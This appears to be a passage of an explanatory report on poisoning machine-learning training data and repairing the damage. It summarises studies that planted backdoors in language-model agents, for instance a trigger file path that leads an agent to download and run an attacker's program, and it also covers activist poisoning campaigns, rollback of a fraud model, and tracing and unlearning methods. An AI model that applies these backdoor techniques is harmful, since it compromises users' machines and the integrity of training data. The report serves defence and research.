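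Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Gibberish attacks, which take the least effort in the laboratory, may therefore be among the easiest to remove in practice.

The team then trained small models on data in which comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. This poison shifted the models' preferences, but post-training on clean data removed much of the shift. About 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

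### Backdoors that survive post-training

The larger models were more vulnerable in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study with several co-authors from Anthropic. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

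Most of the poison was ordinary prose. For example, a note about a software update might mention, as if it were routine, that a certain situation calls for the attacker's command. The trigger was a rare string of symbols in one version of the attack and any file path containing "anthropic" in the other. Such a path could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers. The table shows how often the attack worked after all the post-training.

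| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of test tasks in which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate per attempt may be much lower, since an agent with an 8% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would score 93%. But an attacker may need only one success on one machine.

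Poisoned documents that imitated chat transcripts worked much less well, with a success rate of 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of answering a certain way but does not change what a model has learned as fact. Prose documents, which worked better, are also harder for defenders to filter than transcripts. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

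However, 0.1% of the data meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the study by Souly and colleagues. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked in the largest model, but only on 1.4% of tasks. That figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the file path at this level. So 250 documents can make a model write gibberish, but nobody in these studies has planted a lasting and reliable backdoor in an agent with close to that few. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 comments into the data.

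The studies also leave open what happens in the largest commercial models. In one study, a bias faded faster in larger models, while in the other, a backdoor was stronger in larger models. These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks were very different. The bias affected ordinary questions about well-known companies, and training data contains plenty of other text about them. The backdoor involved a situation that hardly occurs in clean data, so later training included few examples that could correct it.

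### Poison Fountain and the Reddit groups

The activists of 2026 publish their methods and want to make models worse in general. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of bad training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to an anonymous member, the data is computer code with logical errors, and the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

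Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the material out. The experiments with 250 documents are weak evidence of the project's chances, because clean data contains almost nothing that counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger, whereas all the correct code in the training data counteracts faulty code. The campaign would probably need a much larger share of the data to have a noticeable effect. Developers can also run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a comment about Boeing.

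A Reddit group founded the same month had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group describes itself as a community for discussing data poisoning and AI crawlers. In June, members posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it as fact for some time. Benchmark.pl's *AI dało się nabrać. Fake z Reddita "uśmiercił" Trumpa* (2026) also reported the incident.

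This shows that the posts reached a search tool, but not that any model learned from them, because an AI search tool can summarize web pages it has just retrieved. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a similar case, although its title suggests that the false text entered training data. A journalist published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Retraining a large model takes far longer, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through live search.

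DuckDuckGo's answer appears to have been corrected, but any crawl that copied the posts in June still contains them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire. The joke is obvious to human readers, since one post gave the vice president's age as 205. A developer could easily remove the posts of a group like this from training data, because they are all in one place and the group's purpose is public, but could not so easily remove those of a covert campaign spread over thousands of comment sections.

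### Older crawls as a cleaner source

Poison Fountain started in January 2026, so a crawl stored in 2025 cannot contain its data. A crawl from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 contains much less machine-written text than a recent one, though spammers were already generating pages automatically.

Old data protects against poisoning only if the pages themselves were stored. If a team takes a list of addresses from 2018 and downloads the pages today, it gets their current content, and measurements by Carlini and colleagues show that old lists are especially easy to poison. Checking the pages against hashes from 2018 would catch the replacements, but it would also reject every page that has changed for harmless reasons.

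Old crawls can also contain poison. The weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues described in 2023 had existed for years, and earlier Wikipedia snapshots were taken on the same predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks only in image datasets, and only for those made through bought domains. If 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, a crawl with billions of pages could contain many such sets that nobody has noticed. Souly, Graf, Hu and their respective colleagues added poison to existing data and did not compare old crawls with new ones, so their experiments don't show which contain more poison.

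Older data from some sources is easier to clean. Wikipedia publishes a timestamped record of every edit, so a team using a 2022 snapshot can find and remove the edits that editors later undid. Editors have had years to find mistakes in that snapshot, instead of the single day that a delayed snapshot would give them. Most websites have no public edit history, so this method won't work for them.

A model trained only on old crawls lacks recent information. Li and colleagues found a compromise that eases this problem, in which the newest release makes up half of the training data, but the new half can still carry a backdoor. Doubling the amount of clean text did not stop the attack by Souly and colleagues, so mixing in old pages would probably not stop it either.

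Old crawls may be more useful as reference data. A developer could search a new crawl for phrases that appear on hundreds of unrelated sites but in no earlier crawl, then have people review the most suspicious ones. This search might have found the trigger used by Souly and colleagues, but it would not find the file paths used by Hu and colleagues, which are made of ordinary words.

Hu and colleagues recommend tracking where pretraining data comes from, preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They doubt that filtering alone can work, because a filter has to find nearly all the poison. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into a crawl and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a finished agent does, for example by running it in isolation and requiring a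 person to approve risky commands.

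## Restoring earlier data and repairing a poisoned model (2022–2026)

No filter finds all poisoned data, so developers sometimes have to repair a model after training it. They can retrain it on data from before the damage, or they can try to remove only the bad records and whatever the model learned from them. To retrain on earlier data, a team has to know when the bad data began to arrive. Selective removal means identifying the bad records themselves, and studies published since 2022 show that this is much harder.

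### What to store

To keep a snapshot of the data behind each model, the payment company can store each weekly batch once and list the eight batches the model learned from. This takes less space than copying the full eight-week training window every Monday before training, which would store each record eight times. Nobody may change a stored batch. When a customer disputes an old payment, the company adds the new label as a separate, dated entry, so it can reconstruct the labels as they stood on any Monday.

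The list should include a hash of each batch. An intruder who can rewrite a batch can also rewrite a hash stored next to it, so the hashes should be kept by an outside firm or on a separate system with different passwords and staff.

Security agencies recommend a stricter version of this. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance written jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Britain and New Zealand. The agencies advise keeping a signed, append-only record of changes, in which people can add entries but not alter old ones. Under their guidance, whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. The team verifies the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, aborts the run and audits the whole database.

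These measures protect data after it arrives, but the gang's misleading payments come in through the normal channel, so the company would sign them too.

If the company fine-tuned a model from an earlier one, the model's registry entry also has to name that earlier model. Otherwise nobody can tell which later models inherited the damage.

### A rollback step by step

Suppose a gang planted 200 records in each weekly batch from week 11 to week 15. At the end of week 15, a shop reports a series of thefts that the fraud model approved. The company could then proceed as follows:

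1. Stop the next retraining, and suspend the automatic deletion of old batches.
2. Run the stolen payments through the stored weekly models, starting with the newest, and put the first one that blocks them back into use.
3. Find the first bad batch and the route by which the records got in, and close that route.
4. Recompute the hashes of the batches from before the attack.
5. Train a new model from scratch on clean batches.
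6. Test it on the trusted test set and on the thefts that revealed the attack, then release it to a small share of customers before the rest.
7. Use the model records to find everything else that the bad batches affected.

Step 2 takes minutes if the company has kept its old models. The choice of model is provisional, because a model from early in the attack may block these thefts but still have learned something harmful.

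Retraining on weeks 3 to 10 can help even if the company has the model from the end of week 10, which learned from those same weeks. Customers have since reported more of the frauds from that period, so a new model can learn from more complete labels. The company should check any labels that changed during the attack, since the gang may have filed false disputes. It also needs the old records for its next regular retraining, when it will want to combine them with the data from week 16.

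In step 7, the company also has to remove weeks 11 to 15 from the reference data, and staff have to review the payments that the poisoned models approved.

### Searching for the first bad batch

A complaint rarely shows when the bad data began to arrive. Stored summaries of past batches may give a hint, and the company can also search for the starting point by retraining the model.

A company that trains on its full history might notice nothing until week 52. To find the first bad batch, it trains a test model on weeks 1 to 26 only. If this model also approves the thefts, the first bad batch is among those 26 weeks. Otherwise, it came later. Each retraining halves the number of possible weeks, so six retrainings are always enough for 52 weeks (2⁶ = 64). The table shows the search when the first bad week is week 11.

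| Retraining | Training data | Does the model approve the thefts? | Possible first bad weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks 1–26 | Yes | 1–26 |
| 2 | Weeks 1–13 | Yes | 1–13 |
| 3 | Weeks 1–7 | No | 8–13 |
| 4 | Weeks 1–10 | No | 11–13 |
| 5 | Weeks 1–12 | Yes | 11–12 |
| 6 | Weeks 1–11 | Yes | 11 |

The search works only if a test reveals the harm. The company can test with the stolen payments here, but it could not search for a backdoor whose trigger it had never seen.

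The search also works only if the harm persists in later models. If each model is trained on a moving window of eight weeks, the poison from weeks 11 to 15 has dropped out by the end of week 23. A stored model from week 26 would therefore block the thefts, and the search would wrongly continue in the second half of the year. Training every test model on all the weeks up to a given date avoids this, unless a large amount of later clean data weakens the poison's effect.

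Gradual poisoning causes a less visible error, in which the search identifies a week after the poisoning began. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned records to work and the gang adds 50 a week from week 11, the harm first appears in week 15, so the search identifies week 15. Weeks 11 to 14 already contain 200 poisoned records. If a company restored them as clean data, 50 more poisoned records would make the backdoor work. It is safer to go back several weeks before the week the search identifies.

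Training also involves chance, so a test can give the wrong result and send the search into the wrong half of the remaining weeks. The company can train each test model three times and use the majority result, which raises the total from six trainings to 18. This takes an afternoon for a small fraud model, but even six full trainings would be too expensive for a large language model.

### How many weeks to keep

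In the main example, the company discovers the attack at the end of week 15 and wants eight weeks of clean data for its training window. The length of its archive determines what it can recover.

| Archive | Weeks stored | Clean weeks | Clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 8–15 | 8–10 | 30,000 |
| 10 weeks | 6–15 | 6–10 | 50,000 |
| 13 weeks | 3–15 | 3–10 | 80,000 |

An archive as long as the training window leaves only three clean weeks. For a full window the company needs

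weeks to keep = training window + number of weekly batches from the first bad one to discovery,

which is 8 + 5 = 13.

Nobody knows the detection delay in advance, so the company has to plan for a long one. Some frauds take three months (13 weeks) to detect, which suggests keeping at least 8 + 13 = 21 weeks of data. If the investigation lasts two weeks and deletion continues, a 13-week archive will hold weeks 5 to 17, and two of the eight clean weeks will be gone. The rollback therefore begins by suspending deletion.

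Storage costs matter little at this scale. If a payment record takes up one kilobyte, a year of batches is about half a gigabyte. But a company that collects three petabytes a day would have to store 273 petabytes to keep 13 weeks of data. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, that costs about 5.5 million dollars a month. The company could instead keep a random 1% of each old batch and train a weaker model on that sample. A batch with 200 poisoned records would leave only about two in the sample, though, which is too few to trace the attack.

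Another objection is that a restored model is out of date. At the end of week 15, the newest clean records are five weeks old, so the model has not been trained on honest customers' new habits or on fraud that has appeared since. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the subject, as the experiment with old travel and world-news headlines showed.

The loss is temporary if the company has closed the gang's route. Its next training window can combine weeks 4 to 10 with week 16, and by the end of week 23 it will have eight new weeks of clean data. Until then, staff can write simple rules against any new kind of fraud they know about. A company that can't tell how the poison got in can't return to current data this way, because it can't trust week 16 either.

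### Personal data in old snapshots

An unchangeable archive of payments contains personal data. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as it needs the data for the purpose of the processing. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, with exceptions for purposes such as legal claims.

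The retention calculation can help a company justify keeping 21 weeks of records, the period it needs to recover from fraud discovered late. Keeping everything indefinitely would be much harder to justify. Other laws may require a payment company to store transactions for years, but that requirement does not by itself permit the company to train models on them.

Individual erasure requests conflict more directly with keeping a snapshot unchanged. When the company erases one customer's payments, the hash of the whole batch changes, so the batch looks tampered with. If the company hashes each record separately, the hashes of the remaining records still match, and it can explain the gap with a signed log entry.

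A rollback can also undo a deletion by accident. Suppose the company erases a customer's data from the live database in week 13, but a backup from week 10 still contains it. If the company restores that backup, it has to reapply every deletion made since week 10 before training. The gang may ask for erasure of its own records, which would destroy evidence, so the company needs to check whether the exception for legal claims applies.

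The model from week 10 has also learned from the erased customer's payments. Erasure requests like this led to research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that the surest method is to retrain from scratch without those records. This is often too expensive for large models, so researchers have developed faster, approximate methods. Researchers have also become interested in using these methods to repair poisoned models.

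### Models that start from contaminated weights

Restoring clean data is not enough if the next training run starts from a poisoned model, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights without resetting them.

The company's running estimate of the average payment is a simple example of this effect. Suppose the company updates it once a week, and the new batch counts for a tenth of the result. If poison has pushed the estimate 20 euros too high, ten clean weeks reduce the error to 20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7 euros. The error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Restoring the estimate from before the attack would remove it at once.

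Neural networks are less predictable than this. Later training on clean data removed much of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted, but it did not remove the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model. To be safe, a team has to go back to weights saved before the first bad batch or retrain from scratch.

A team that builds on another developer's model may have no such weights, since its own snapshots don't help if the original developer's data was poisoned. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore advises users to record which data was used to train each earlier model that theirs is built on, and to ask developers for assurances about that data.

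Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether unlearning could repair a poisoned model's weights directly. They poisoned image classifiers and language models with attacks including indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors. They then gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have. None of the eight removed the effects of every kind of attack, even with a fairly large amount of computation.

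One of their tests can detect traces of training data that do not show up in a model's accuracy. The researchers added weak random noise to some training images and kept a copy of the noise. When a model has learned from these images, its response to small changes in them correlates slightly with the stored noise. After perfect unlearning, the stored noise should correlate no better than fresh noise, so any remaining difference shows that the model has retained some trace of the images.

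*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also assumes that the defender knows all the poison. Two of the methods it compares preserved the model's overall accuracy after an attack with false labels, but the model still gave those labels to nearly all the poisoned images. Checking only overall accuracy would therefore make such a repair look successful.

### Tracing an attack to its records

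A rollback to week 10 discards 50,000 records to remove 1,000 poisoned ones. If the company could identify those 1,000, it could keep the other 49,000 and stay up to date.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to find poisoned training records from a single wrong decision. The investigator needs the input that the model got wrong, the wrong label, the model and all its training data, but doesn't need to know how the attack worked. The method looks for groups of records because poisoned records usually do harm only together and the effect of a single record is hard to measure. An older technique that estimates the influence of single records found less than 69% of the poison in a simple test. On a collection of over a million images, it had not finished when it reached the researchers' 15-day time limit.

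The group method works as follows:

1. For every training record, calculate in which direction the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that record.
2. Sort the records into two clusters according to these directions.
3. Make the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every label the same probability on those records while keeping its answers on all the others.
4. Show the altered model the input from the attack. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the cluster is innocent, and the investigator sets it aside.
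5. Repeat the process on the remaining records until no more innocent clusters can be split off.

In one test, the poisoned model's average loss on the attacker's chosen wrong label was 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98% confidence), while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The difference is so large that approximate unlearning is good enough for tracing the poisoned data, even though similar methods often fail to repair a model.

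Shan and colleagues tried this on 1,000 wrong decisions for each attack. Precision and recall here refer to poisoned records instead of corrupted batches.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
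| Backdoor with false labels | 2.6 million photographs of faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 minutes |
| Targeted attack with correct labels | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 600,000 computer programs | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

The poisoned records that the method missed seem to have done little harm. When the researchers removed these records and repeated the attack with glasses, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned records at random lowered it by 1.02%.

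They also tested the method against attacks designed to evade it, for instance by making poisoned records resemble harmless ones. In the largest face collection, precision was still 95.9% when the disguise was strong enough to cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%. With a stronger disguise, the attack stopped working altogether.

Shan and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model, and it never identified poisoning as the cause. But an attacker might still construct an input that makes the method implicate an innocent data supplier. The researchers therefore want a person to confirm the result and a tamper-resistant record of where each piece of data came from before anyone accuses a supplier.

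The 2022 method did much worse in later tests on programming assistants. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code-completion models on 80,000 clean files and, in most tests, 20 poisoned ones. The poisoned files planted backdoors that made the models suggest insecure code. The method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

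Gao and colleagues attribute this to attackers designing such files to look harmless, which keeps them from forming a separate cluster. The amount of poison may also matter, since it made up 10% of the training data in the 2022 tests of backdoors with false labels, compared with 0.025% here.

Their own method, CodeTracer, relies on the bad suggestion's resemblance to the training files the model learned it from. A language model first describes what is unsafe about the suggestion. A search program then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each contains the same unsafe logic. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After Gao and colleagues removed the files it traced, the attacks succeeded in at most 3% of cases. Tracing one incident took up to 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents.

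In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. That is only 0.05% of the 80,000 files, but because the data contained just 20 poisoned files, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Losing 40 clean files hardly affects the model, so this is precise enough for a repair, though not for accusing the people who wrote the files.

This approach suits code because the harm is visible in the text. When a fraud model wrongly approves a payment, it outputs only a single label, which gives no information about the records that led to it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a more general method for classifiers, which trains a second model to learn the backdoor as well as possible while forgetting ordinary examples, then uses that model to separate poisoned data from clean data.

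Federated learning has no central dataset to trace, because many devices train a shared model on their own data and send in only the changes to its weights. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding which participants poisoned a model that is already in use. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically need information about the weight changes that was saved during training, so the operator has to archive that instead of the data.

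### Removing poison when only part of it is known

The usual way to find bad data without a traced attack is to inspect a sample. If staff carefully examine a random 10% of the records and recognise every poisoned one, they will find about 10% of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied whether a team can repair a model from such a sample. They describe the team's knowledge by

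α = number of poisoned records found / number of all poisoned records.

In their main backdoor experiment, 500 of 50,000 training images carried a small pattern of white pixels and a false label. They removed the known poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch on the rest. This brought no improvement when they had found less than 80% of the poisoned images. With 80% removed, 100 poisoned images remained, or 0.2% of the data, and the retrained model learned the backdoor again from these. A team relying on random inspection would have to check more than 80% of its data before this repair had any effect.

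By contrast, when Goel and colleagues mislabelled data without adding a trigger, swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, retraining helped more as they removed more of the bad labels. Removing only some of the bad data is therefore worthwhile against ordinary labelling errors but may not help at all against a backdoor.

One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It measures how much each weight matters for the known poison relative to the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights for which this ratio is unusually high. The backdoor seems to depend on a few such weights. The method failed completely on the confusion between cats and dogs, which was spread over many weights.

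The repair also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images, by nine percentage points from 90.5% on one collection and by three points from 73.8% on another. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average accuracy loss in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%. A fraud model that becomes 1.41 percentage points less accurate makes 141 more mistakes in 10,000 payments, so a restored model that is a few weeks old may still do better.

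*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tries to locate the backdoor in the weights by fine-tuning the model on examples with the trigger and seeing how the weights change. This is easiest when the defender has examples of the true trigger. The paper also covers the case where the defender has only a small set of clean data, which is another reason to protect some old records.

In the payment example, the company could find 800 of the gang's 1,000 records by inspection, or 970 by tracing with 97% recall. The table compares these repairs with a full rollback.

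| Repair at the end of week 15 | What the company must know | Training records | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on weeks 3–10 | When the attack began | 80,000, none newer than week 10 | 0 |
| Train on weeks 8–15 without the 800 records found | Which records are bad | 79,200, up to date | 200 |
| Train on weeks 8–15 without the 970 records traced | Which records are bad | 79,030, up to date | 30 |

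The 200 remaining poisoned records make up 0.25% of the data, slightly more than the share that preserved the backdoor in the image experiment. Whether 30 would be enough to preserve it depends on the attack. The company doesn't know how many poisoned records it has missed. The rollback avoids this problem by discarding whole weeks of data, including good records, as long as the company has correctly identified when the poisoning began.

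A cautious company could immediately deploy a model trained on data from weeks 3 to 10, then trace the poison in weeks 11 to 15 and add the remaining records if a model trained with them still blocks the gang's thefts.

### Official and industry guidance

*MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to keep versions of both data and models and to have a rollback plan. It lists the lack of such a plan as a common mistake and rates the risk of ignoring its advice on poisoning as high. The page does not explain how to find the last sound version or how long to keep old ones. It cites no tests, only AWS's own documents, videos and examples, and most of the tools it recommends are AWS products.

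*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 joint guidance announced by the NSA (2025), is more thorough about protecting data. It covers hashes, signatures and records of origin, and mentions planning for incidents, but it does not describe how to return to an earlier dataset or model. Its advice on web data relies on Carlini and colleagues' measurements of expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. For records of origin, the agencies mostly cite other guidance and a broad survey, and they give no measurements of how much these records speed up recovery.

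The agencies also write that slow changes more probably come from natural drift, and abrupt ones from an attacker. This could mislead an investigator, because the Boiling Frog attack of 2008 worked by changing the data slowly. Abrupt changes can also happen without an attacker. The agencies' own first example of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in models trained on very different amounts of clean text.

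Following the advice not to store suspicious data can also make recovery harder, because rejected records can help a team recognise related ones that passed the check. It makes sense to keep rejected records for a limited time in a separate place that no training program can read.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures with a common terminology. The shared terms can help teams describe incidents consistently, but a classification of countermeasures does not show how well a particular rollback procedure works.

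Neither AWS nor the agencies describe a real case in which a team discovered bad training data, restored an earlier snapshot and measured the result. The studies of tracing and unlearning don't either, because the researchers planted the poison themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces bad behaviour in language models to training examples, explains that nobody knows for certain which examples in a real collection caused the behaviour, so researchers can't check whether a method has found the right ones. A company can run a similar exercise by planting harmless marked records in a copy of its data, then timing how long its staff take to find the first batch that contains them and release a clean model.
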